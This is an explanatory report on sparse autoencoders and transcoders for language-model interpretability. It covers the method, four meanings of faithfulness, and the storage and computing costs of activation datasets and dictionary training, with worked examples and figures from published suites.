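# Sparse autoencoders for interpretability: faithfulness, computing cost and storage

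## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what could be wrong with its account

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The SAE takes the list of numbers that the model computes at some point in its processing and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as Korean text or legal language, so that people can tell what the model was representing at that moment by reading the few active entries. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations.

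Sparse autoencoders build on sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers used in the 1990s to break images and other signals into reusable parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to small language models. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI to GPT-4 in 2024, and Google DeepMind applied it to its openly available Gemma 2 models.

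The method raises three concerns. The first is faithfulness, or whether the SAE's account is true of the model. The other two are how much computing the work takes and how much storage its data and weights need. Google DeepMind's collection for Gemma 2 alone involved about 20 pebibytes of saved activations.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's information separately. An activation is the vector (list of numbers) that the model computes for one token at one site, meaning one place in the stack.

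Sparse autoencoders are most often trained on the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a running vector that every layer reads from and adds its own result to. After layer 12, then, a token's residual stream equals its starting vector plus the outputs of twelve attention blocks and twelve MLPs. An engineer could rotate all the axes of the residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model with identical behaviour. So there is no reason to expect the 300th number in the vector to mean anything by itself.

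Inside an MLP the axes do matter, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. These numbers are the neurons. A neuron could in principle stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

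### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more features than there are numbers in its activations. It is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons and was the original motivation for SAEs. A model can represent this many features if each has its own direction in the space of possible activations and the directions overlap a little. "Feature" here always means a concept or variable that the model itself represents, but a more precise definition is hard to give. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and commits to none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect the behaviour that goes with it.

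A flat plane can show how a model represents more features than it has dimensions, and how this causes interference. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but five features can share the plane if their directions are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, the reading along each neighbouring direction is 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), although neither neighbour is present. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes this interference. The feature that is present then reads 0.69, and the other four read zero.

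When two features are present at once with an absent one between them, the reading is 0.62 for the absent feature and 0.19 for each of the present ones, so the filter keeps only the absent one. Packing features this tightly works only if they are sparse, meaning that they seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data to see whether they would find this solution. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were nearly always present, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them, although they interfered with one another. Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis that large language models do the same. Most work on this hypothesis assumes uncorrelated features, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics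 to Feature Geometry*.

If the hypothesis holds, each activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder tries to find that set, and the weights for each token, from the activations alone.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE does this with one hidden layer. Write x for an activation of n numbers.

```
code:             f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)
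reconstruction:   x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec
loss:             L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)
```

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function σ that leaves most of the results at zero. The result is the code f, a list of M numbers, where M is usually much larger than n. Each position in f is called a latent, and its column in the decoder matrix is its direction. The decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active latent's direction by its value and adding the results. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and M is its width.

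The loss has two terms. The squared error penalizes bad reconstruction, S penalizes codes that aren't sparse, and λ sets the weight of S relative to the squared error. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the two aims as in tension. Neither term depends on what the model later does with the activation or on whether a person could make sense of the latents.

Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder because a more powerful method might recover information that the model's own layers cannot read. An account built on such information would not explain the model's behaviour. Older dictionary-learning algorithms run this risk because they search for a good code for each activation separately. The simple encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be roughly as able as the model to pick out features.

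This report uses "latent" for a part of the SAE and "feature" for a part of the model. Many early papers used "feature" for both, until *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), among others, separated the words. Using one word for both assumes that a given latent matches a feature, which has to be tested.

Four rules for enforcing sparsity recur in the literature:

- ReLU with L1: σ sets negative values to zero, and the loss charges λ times the sum of the code's entries, which pushes small entries to zero but also shrinks the large ones.
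- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*: σ keeps the k largest entries for each token and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*: σ keeps the n × k largest entries across a batch of n tokens, so one token can use more latents than another, and after training a fixed threshold replaces the batch comparison.
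- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues: each latent has its own learned threshold, σ zeroes values below it and leaves values above it untouched, and the loss charges λ for every active latent.

### A worked example

Take the activation (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) and an SAE of width 5. Every encoder bias is −0.1 and the decoder bias is zero.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Before σ | After ReLU | Direction |
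|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.9 | 1.9 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 5 | (−1, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.06 | 0.06 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

With ReLU the code is (0, 0, 0.4, 1.9, 0.06). The reconstruction is 0.4 times direction 3, plus 1.9 times direction 4, plus 0.06 times direction 5, or about (1.14, 1.56, 0.45). The squared error is about 0.008. TopK with k = 2 sets latent 5 to zero, which makes the code sparser but the reconstruction less accurate: it becomes (1.14, 1.52, 0.40), and the squared error rises to 0.02.

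L1 shrinks the active entries in the code, as we can see with the same numbers. Latents 3 and 4 could rebuild this activation perfectly with the values 0.5 and 2.0. With λ = 0.2, that code has a loss of 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.50, while the code with 0.4 and 1.9 has a loss of 0.02 + 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.48, so training favours the worse reconstruction. Training could reduce the penalty further by making the code tiny and the directions long, which is why SAEs of this kind hold every direction at length 1. The other three rules avoid the shrinkage because they don't penalise the size of an active entry.

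The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. On this one token, 3 latents are active under ReLU and 2 under TopK. Researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the SAE's mean squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. Explained variance is one minus the FVU. If the average activation at this site were (0.2, 0.6, 0.5), guessing it would give a squared error of 2.0 on this token. The TopK code's squared error is 0.02, so its FVU would be 1%, though the real measure averages over many tokens.

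### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead models an MLP's computation. It uses the same equations as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output, so that its few active latents represent what the MLP computed.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does this for all layers together. Each latent reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers, with a separate direction for each. The reconstructed MLP output at layer 5 is therefore a sum of contributions from latents at layers 1 to 5. Researchers can replace every MLP with these reconstructions and trace which latents affect which others, producing a graph called a circuit.

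### Four things "faithful" can mean

People who ask whether an SAE is faithful may be asking any of four questions, and the answers can differ.

An SAE has predictive faithfulness if using its reconstructions leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Researchers test this by splicing, which means running the model, replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and letting the remaining layers continue from there. The resulting rise in the model's prediction loss is called the delta loss.

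Faithfulness can also mean that the latents match features the model has, which is called representational faithfulness. This is harder to test, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare against. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models consist of features in any deep sense or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

Mechanistic faithfulness is stricter still, since it requires the sparse account to reach the output by the same steps as the model. Suppose an MLP adds two digits by a general procedure. A transcoder with one latent for each of the 100 possible pairs could give the right sum every time, but a circuit built from it would show a lookup table instead of that procedure.

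The last question is whether a latent's description is accurate. Someone, often another language model, writes the description from texts on which the latent fires, and even a good latent can be described badly. Gao and colleagues recall a case from earlier work in which a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well because it covered every case where the unit fired, but it was wrong about all the other places where the word occurs.

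The worked example shows how an SAE can pass one test and fail another. Suppose that the model uses the first number for "this text is French" and the second for "this text is a contract", and that later layers use the two separately. Suppose also that the SAE has no shrinkage, so that latents 3 and 4 take the values 0.5 and 2.0. The reconstruction is then exact, so splicing it in cannot change any output, and the delta loss is zero. But the code uses a single latent for "French contract", while the model has two separate features. The code (1.2, 1.6, 0.5, 0, 0) would reconstruct the activation just as well and represent the two features separately, but it uses three latents instead of two, so the pressure towards sparsity favours the first code.

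Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with a latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token but would have no structure. Conversely, every latent might match a real feature while the reconstruction misses a small part of the activation to which later layers are very sensitive, which would change the model's predictions.

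### From activations to explanations

A project that uses SAEs goes through six steps, and the concerns enter at different ones.

1. Collect activations. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and record the vectors at the chosen site. This takes computing, and it already bears on faithfulness, because an SAE cannot learn features that the text never calls up.
2. Store them. Each token becomes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the activations take up far more room than the text. The alternative is to generate them afresh for each training run, which exchanges storage for computing.
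3. Train the SAE. Computing grows with the width and with the number of tokens, and it multiplies when researchers train several SAEs to find a good λ. Economies here can damage the account, since a narrow dictionary or a short run may miss rare features.
4. Keep the dictionary and run it. The encoder and decoder each hold n × M weights, so a million latents on activations of 4,000 numbers come to 8 billion weights. This is also the point at which splicing can test predictive faithfulness.
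5. Describe the latents. The risk is an inaccurate description, and checking for one costs computing, because the checker has to read examples for every latent, including examples on which it stays silent.
6. Build circuits. Mechanistic faithfulness is at stake here, along with every error from the earlier steps, and a CLT adds storage of its own because each latent needs a direction for every layer to which it writes.

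## Collecting and storing activations

*How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) puts a token of text at two bytes and its activation at up to several kilobytes. The activations from a single site come to many terabytes over billions of tokens.

### The storage formula

```
bytes = tokens × numbers per activation × bytes per number × sites
```

Meta's Llama-3.1 8B has activations of 4,096 numbers. In a 16-bit format each number takes two bytes, so one activation takes 8,192 bytes, or 8 KiB. At that rate 1.28 billion tokens from one site take 9.54 TiB. (A tebibyte, TiB, is about 1.1 trillion bytes, and a pebibyte, PiB, is 1,024 TiB.)

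Each activation in Gemma 2 9B consists of 3,584 numbers. Google DeepMind stored them in a 32-bit format for Gemma Scope, its collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, so each activation takes up 14 KiB. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one site therefore take up 104 TiB, which Lieberum and colleagues report as about 100 TiB.

The storage formula does not include the number of weights in the model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Three billion tokens at one layer took about 33 TB after compression, or 11 KB per token. That is about a third more per token than Llama-3.1 8B needs without compression, although Kimi K2 Thinking has over 100 times as many parameters. As models get larger, the computing needed to produce an activation generally grows faster than the space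 needed to store it, so the case for storing activations rather than recomputing them gets stronger.

### Gemma Scope's data pipeline

Lieberum and colleagues read activations at three sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and so 126 sites, which take up about 12 PiB at 100 TiB each. The 78 sites of Gemma 2 2B bring the total to about 17 PiB. The whole collection reached about 20 PiB, which the team compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. It grew to this size because the widest SAEs trained on 16 billion tokens, and because the team also read three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model and kept a reserve of extra tokens.

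Neighbouring tokens come from the same text, so researchers shuffle the activations before training. Otherwise, the SAE can learn spurious patterns that depend on the order, as Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* explains. Shuffling is easy while the data fits in memory. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic had 100 billion activations of 1 KB each, or 100 TB, and its shuffling program took days because each parallel job had to read all the data.

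Anthropic then switched to a multi-pass shuffle. In the first pass, each job reads its own share of the data, shuffles it in memory and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs make up the first hundredth of the final order, but their contents still need to be shuffled together. Each further pass makes the remaining shuffles 100 times smaller. If a job can hold 100 GB in memory, two passes are enough for 10 TB and three for a petabyte.

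Gemma Scope shuffled activations only within buckets of about a million. The team guesses that a perfect shuffle would not have improved the SAEs much, but they did not check this systematically.

Reading the data back was harder because an SAE has only one hidden layer and so gets through training data quickly. One SAE on Gemma 2 9B needs more than 1 GiB per second from disk to keep training from waiting for data. A batch of 4,096 activations takes up 56 MiB, so 1 GiB per second is about 18 batches per second. The team usually trained several SAEs on the same site with different sparsity settings, and reading the disk separately for each would have multiplied the demand.

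To solve this, the team put shared servers between the disks and the training jobs. Each site had several servers, each handling its own slice of the data. A server kept a stock of batches in memory, sent them to jobs on request, and replaced the oldest with new ones from disk. Jobs ran at different speeds, so each kept a record of the batches it had used, and a server could go through its data again for a job that had fallen behind. As a result, SAEs for the same site were not all trained on the same data in the same order. The team thought the gain in efficiency was worth this.

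Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, about five times the roughly 22.5 petabytes (20 PiB) for the first collection. The team kept the shuffling method and the three sites per layer, but covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They also trained transcoders on every layer.

### Storing or regenerating

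Instead of storing activations, one can generate them during training and discard them after use. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. The ratio depends on the model and hardware, but they expect the conclusion to hold in general.

The comparison matters because projects reuse activations. Gemma Scope released more than 2,000 SAEs for a little over 200 sites, or nearly ten per site, not counting any runs the team discarded. Storing the activations also let the team retrain an SAE at any time and vary the sparsity without fixing the other settings first.

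They name three conditions that favour generating activations on the fly: disk space is strictly limited, the disks are too slow to feed the training jobs, or the researchers know every setting in advance. In the last case, one run of the model could feed all the SAEs together.

EleutherAI's training library, documented in *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, computes activations during training instead of storing them. This lets it handle very large models and datasets, but it has to recompute the activations for each new choice of settings.

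In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe a library for cross-layer transcoders that can either store activations or generate them on the fly. They found reading from disk faster than either computing activations or writing them, so storing activations saves time after enough reuses, and sooner if several machines share the work of generating them. Yet they recommend on-the-fly generation for quick experiments with architectures and settings, whereas Lieberum and colleagues found storage most useful for such experiments. The two groups probably have different experiments in mind. A short trial may end before a cache of several terabytes would have been ready, while a long series of full training runs saves many times more time than the cache took to create.

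Generating activations from a very large model takes substantial engineering work. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running language models at high speed. Such programs pack tokens from unrelated texts together and cut long texts into chunks, so the activations do not come out text by text. Goodfire's version first copies each activation to a spare area of GPU memory so that the model can keep running. A separate process moves the copies to main memory, and another sorts them by text and position, compresses them and writes them to disk.

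Each group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second this way, and ten groups needed about six hours for the 3 billion tokens. Without a stored copy, a team would have to repeat those 480 GPU-hours of computation for every training run.

### Using fewer bytes per number

Storage is proportional to each factor in the formula, and the number of bytes per value is the simplest to change. Storing each value in 16 bits instead of 32 would have halved Gemma Scope's 17 PiB. Using fewer than 16 bits saves more, but the rounding errors might change what the SAE learns.

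Yeung measured how compressing stored activations changes the latents an SAE learns, using two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. For each storage format, Yeung trained one SAE on the original activations and another on the compressed ones, with the same random seed and the same tokens in the same order. Yeung then counted how many latents in the first SAE had a close match in the second. Two latents counted as a close match if their values on held-out tokens had a correlation above 0.9.

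The share of matched latents has to be judged against a baseline, because SAE training is unstable. Changing one in a million stored values by the smallest step a 32-bit format allows reduced the share to 70.5%, and changing only the random seed reduced it to 23%. Every project picks its seed arbitrarily, so Yeung accepts a storage format if it leaves more latents matched than a change of seed does.

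| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | Bytes per token | Latents matched | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,536 | 59% | 13.55% |
| 8-bit, standardised | 772 | 53% | 13.56% |
| 4-bit, standardised | 388 | 38% | 13.59% |
| 4-bit, plain | 388 | 16% | 19.68% |
| Original data, new seed | 3,072 | 23% | 13.55% |

Plain 4-bit storage fails because a few positions in the vector hold much larger values than the rest. Suppose one position holds 70 and all the others lie between −3 and 3. With 4 bits and a single scale for the whole vector, the available values are about 10 apart, so every number except the largest rounds to zero. Standardising avoids this by subtracting each position's average and dividing by its standard deviation before rounding. (The standardised formats in the table also rotate the vector, but Yeung found that rotation made no detectable difference at 4 bits.)

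Reconstruction error is a poor guide here, as the last column shows. The error barely changes between the 16-bit and standardised 4-bit formats, while the share of matched latents falls from 59% to 38%.

Yeung also tested whether matched latents affect the model in the same way. With standardised 4-bit storage, 38.7% of latents changed GPT-2's predictions in nearly the same way when removed as their closest matches did. With a different seed, the figure was 23.0%. So 4-bit storage changes the dictionary, but less than a new seed does.

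The margin over a new seed shrinks with longer training. At ten times the original training length, SAEs trained on standardised 4-bit activations matched 46.3% of latents, compared with 42.3% for those trained with a new seed. The space saved also brought little benefit. Yeung used the same number of bytes to store either 20 million tokens at 16 bits or 79 million at 4 bits, and the resulting SAEs agreed equally well with reference SAEs trained on fresh text. Training with compressed storage ran at most 1.09 times as fast. These results come from TopK SAEs on small models, with at most 328 million training presentations. For JumpReLU SAEs, the acceptable formats gave results too close to the new-seed baseline to rank.

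Compression matters more for cross-layer transcoders because they need activations from every layer. Draye and colleagues estimate that the activations for 300 million tokens from Llama-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers, take up about 20 TB. Their library stores 8-bit numbers with one scale per layer and then applies general-purpose compression, which reduces the cache to about 4 TB. They report a 12.5% error in the stored activations. Yeung's 8-bit formats had errors below 3% and the standardised 4-bit format about 10%, so if both papers measure error in the same way, using one scale per layer loses more precision than 8-bit storage has to. Draye and colleagues measured the effect of compression on storage and speed, but did not compare the latents learned with and without it.

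### Replaying a smaller buffer

If an SAE gets fresh activations at every training step, storage grows with the length of training. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) asked whether an SAE could instead make many passes over a smaller buffer of activations, as Yeung's SAEs did in the longest runs.

The main experiment consists of 96 training runs on the residual stream after layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, all using BatchTopK with an average of 32 active latents. The runs cover every combination of four widths (from 16,000 to 128,000 latents), three training lengths (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion presentations) and eight buffer sizes. The largest buffer has a fresh activation for every presentation, and the smallest has 1/128 as many. For a given training length, the SAE takes the same number of training steps at every buffer size, so only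 the variety of the data changes.

Very small buffers did harm. With 128 million presentations and 32,000 latents, explained variance was 0.587 when the buffer held one million activations and 0.661 when every activation was fresh. Larger buffers soon caught up, however. Koriagin and colleagues call a buffer sufficient if explained variance is within 0.005 of the best value for that width and training length. These are the smallest sufficient buffers at 1.28 billion presentations:

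| Width | Best explained variance | Activations in buffer | Storage | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 153 GiB | 64× |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 305 GiB | 32× |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 610 GiB | 16× |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 1.19 TiB | 8× |

The buffer has to grow in proportion to the SAE's width, at about 1,250 distinct activations per latent. No SAE in this study had as many as a million latents, but if the ratio held at that width, the buffer would have to hold about 1.3 billion activations, a twelfth of the number Gemma Scope used for its widest SAEs.

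Koriagin and colleagues summarise the value of repeating activations with an effective count, adapted from earlier work on training language models with limited text. Here U is the number of distinct activations, N is the total number of presentations and D is the width.

```
R     = N / U − 1                              (repeats per activation)
N_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − exp(−R / R*)))      (equivalent fresh activations)
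R*    = 103.3 × D^−0.526
EV    = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^−0.486 − 0.440 × N_eff^−0.477
```

Here D is in thousands of latents, N_eff is in millions of activations, and EV is explained variance. The constant R* sets how quickly repeated activations lose their value. A repeat is worth nearly as much as a fresh activation when R is far below R*, but when R is far above it, further passes add almost nothing and the effective count levels off at U × (1 + R*).

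Wider SAEs benefit less from repeated activations because R* falls as the width grows, from about 24 at 16,000 latents to about 8 at 128,000. By the formula, a buffer of 20 million activations replayed 64 times is equivalent to about 466 million fresh activations for the narrowest SAE and about 181 million for the widest.

The formula fits the 96 runs with a typical error of 0.0048, almost as large as the 0.005 tolerance used to judge whether a buffer is sufficient. It can therefore suggest a buffer size but not establish that the size is sufficient. For six of the twelve combinations of width and training length, it gave the same buffer size as the measurements, and for the other six it gave the next larger size. It also predicted the results at 640 million presentations from those at the other two training lengths. Its predictions for the widest SAE from the three narrower ones were good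 only for the longest training.

Explained variance also levelled off in two other layers of Llama-3.1 8B, in three sizes of Qwen3, and when TopK or JumpReLU replaced BatchTopK. The size of the saving is less certain. At 32,000 latents and 640 million presentations, Python code and general web text each needed a buffer of 40 million, but mathematical text needed 80 million. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the buffer needed at three of the four widths.

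Koriagin and colleagues also tested 24 of the SAEs on SAEBench, a set of interpretability benchmarks. Simple classifiers built on the latents did about equally well at every buffer size. Automated interpretability scores were always high, but at two of the three widths they came close to their best only at 160 million activations, two to four times the recommended buffer. Feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a more general latent's cases, did not improve steadily with more varied data, and at two widths it got worse. They trained each SAE in the grid only once, so some of these small differences may be noise.

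Yeung's experiments give some independent support for replay. GPT-2 SAEs trained with different seeds matched on 33.3% of their latents after about five passes over 20 million tokens, and on 33.4% after one pass over 98.5 million.

Replay can also save compute, since the language model has to produce only U activations instead of N. If producing an activation takes four times as much compute as training the SAE on it once, generating a sixteenth as many activations and replaying them would cut the total compute to a quarter. This figure is idealised because it leaves out the time spent storing and reading activations, and Koriagin and colleagues did not time complete runs.

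### What a smaller buffer can miss

Replay cannot supply a feature that never occurs in the buffer. Koriagin and colleagues note that if activations were independent samples, a feature that occurs with probability p would be missing from a buffer of U activations with probability (1 − p)^U. The chance of missing it rises quickly as features become rarer:

| Feature occurs once in | 20 million in buffer | 160 million in buffer | 1.28 billion in buffer |
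|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 14% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 100 million tokens | 82% | 20% | under 0.001% |
| 1 billion tokens | 98% | 85% | 28% |

In the middle row, where p is 10⁻⁸, the feature would appear about 13 times in 1.28 billion fresh tokens, almost certainly in different contexts. Training for 64 passes over 20 million tokens also gives an average of about 13 presentations, but there is an 82% chance that the feature never appears in those tokens. In most of the remaining cases it appears once, and the SAE trains on that one example 64 times. A latent fitted to one example may describe that particular sentence instead of the feature.

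Real activations aren't independent, which makes rare features easier to miss. A rare subject tends to fill a paragraph and then not come up again for a long time. If the feature in the middle row always occurred in runs of ten tokens, 1.28 billion tokens would contain only 1.28 runs on average, and the chance of missing the feature would rise from almost zero to about 28%.

Losing such a feature would barely change explained variance. The test set in this study held a million tokens, so the chance that it contained even one example of a feature that occurs on one token in 100 million is about 1%. A larger test set would not help much. Even if an SAE without the feature explained none of the variance on the tokens where the feature occurs, total explained variance would fall by only about 0.00000001. About 500,000 such features would have to be missing before the drop reached the tolerance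 of 0.005. Yeung's comparison of replayed and fresh text would not detect the loss either, because it counts only latents that are active on more than one token in a thousand.

A small buffer mainly harms wide SAEs, which have enough latents to represent rare features. An SAE with 16,000 latents would probably not learn a latent for a feature that occurs 13 times in its training data, so a small buffer makes little difference to it. A team training a wide SAE could choose the buffer size based on the rarest feature it hopes to find. If samples are independent and a feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens, a buffer needs about 3/p activations for a 95% chance of containing the feature at least once. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens, that is 300 million activations, or 2.2 TiB at one site in Llama-3.1 8B.

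## The computing needed to train a dictionary

Training one SAE takes much less computing than training the language model it describes. The total becomes large because projects train hundreds or thousands of SAEs, and because capturing rare features requires very wide dictionaries.

### The cost of one SAE

An SAE of width M on activations of n numbers has about 2nM weights, half of them in the encoder and half in the decoder. In training, each weight takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token. Two of these help compute the reconstruction, and the other four help work out how the weights should change. This is a general rule for neural networks, which Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, apply to SAEs:

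```
weights    = 2 × n × M
operations = 6 × weights × tokens = 12 × n × M × tokens
```

An SAE of width 131,072 trained on 3,584-dimensional activations from Gemma 2 9B has 940 million weights. Training it takes 5.6 billion operations per token, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ for 8 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds for a batch of 4,096 activations at this width, on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, the 1.95 million batches in 8 billion tokens take just over 24 hours.

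Producing the activations also takes computing. Running a language model without training it takes about two operations per weight per token, or 18 billion operations per token for Gemma 2 9B. That is three times as much computing as training a single SAE of this width, or one and a half times if the run stops at the middle layer. But one full run produces activations for all 126 sites, and training an SAE at every site takes about 40 times as much computing as the run.

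### The bill for a whole suite

The table applies the formula to the main SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 9B, counting one sparsity setting for each.

| Width | Tokens | Operations per SAE | Sites | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 126 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 126 | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 3 | 2.2 × 10²¹ |

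An SAE with a million latents takes 16 times as much computation to train as one with 131,072, because it is eight times as wide and trains on twice as many tokens. Adding the intermediate widths and the SAEs for the other Gemma 2 models brings the total to about 1.2 × 10²² operations. The team released SAEs at about five sparsity settings for each combination of width and site, which raises the total to about 6 × 10²² operations, or 1,300 days on the eight chips.

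GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, so this estimate comes to 19% of its training compute. Lieberum and colleagues put the real figure at over 20%. In their announcement of the suite, they also put the suite's compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B learned from. Running the language models accounts for only a small part of the total because the team stored the activations. One pass of Gemma 2 9B over 16 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations.

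Google DeepMind's second collection is much larger than its first, even though it uses only two widths and two sparsity settings at most layers of Gemma 3. An activation in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, so an SAE with 262,144 latents has 2.8 billion weights. The collection has 372 SAEs of this width for the 27B model, covering three sites in each of 62 layers at two sparsity settings. Together they hold about a trillion weights, excluding the transcoders and the SAEs for the four smaller models.

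Few groups have the computing to train a full suite of sparse autoencoders. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) still call this "highly resource-intensive" in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Using 14 GPUs, they trained autoencoders at three sites in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but only on the residual stream of the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B.

### Why dictionaries have to be wide

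In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the widest SAE, so the dictionary evidently missed some of what the model represented.

The team then looked for latents that matched particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and checked the results against how often each name occurred in text like the SAE's training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually had none. In an SAE with N live latents, meaning those that still activate at the end of training, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent if it occurred a little less than once in N tokens. The widest SAE had about 12 million live latents.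 By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion to have an even chance of containing a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

A combination of latents can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone searching the dictionary for New York City would not find it under one entry.

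Wider dictionaries also need more data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the number of tokens must grow in proportion to the width, and the computation grows with the square of the width. Each of Gemma Scope's million-latent SAEs took 16 billion tokens and 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train. If data needs grow this way, training a billion-latent SAE for just one site would take about 15 trillion tokens and 7 × 10²⁶ operations, over a thousand times the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B.

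Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding them in every layer would take much more computing than training the model did. They wrote that this "won't be tenable" and called for SAEs that need less computing to run or can learn rare features from less data.

### How error falls with width and computing

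In 2024, Templeton and colleagues varied the dictionary's width and the number of training steps to find the combination with the lowest loss for each compute budget. That loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. As the budget grew, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so each latent got fewer training tokens. Rare features need more tokens per latent, but they have almost no effect on the loss.

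For SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted this curve:

```
FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084
```

Here C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Raising C from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth, a 10,000-fold increase, reduces the unexplained variance from 41% to 24%. The constant 0.09 is the error that would remain no matter how much compute was used. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may come from noise or other structure in the activations that is much harder to model.

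They also doubt that this is the right curve to follow, because a wider dictionary has an easier job and can reach a lower error without having better latents. So they also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving, and fitted the result to the width M and the number of active latents k. With 32 active latents, their fit reduces to approximately:

```
FVU = 0.20 + 1.49 × M^−0.163
```

Doubling the width reduces the error in excess of 0.20 by about 11%, and halving that excess takes about 70 times the width. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew as about M^0.65, where M is the width, so an SAE 70 times as wide would need about 16 times as many tokens and over 1,000 times the computing. Gao and colleagues note that the number of tokens cannot grow more slowly than the width indefinitely, because the number of tokens each latent trains on would approach zero.

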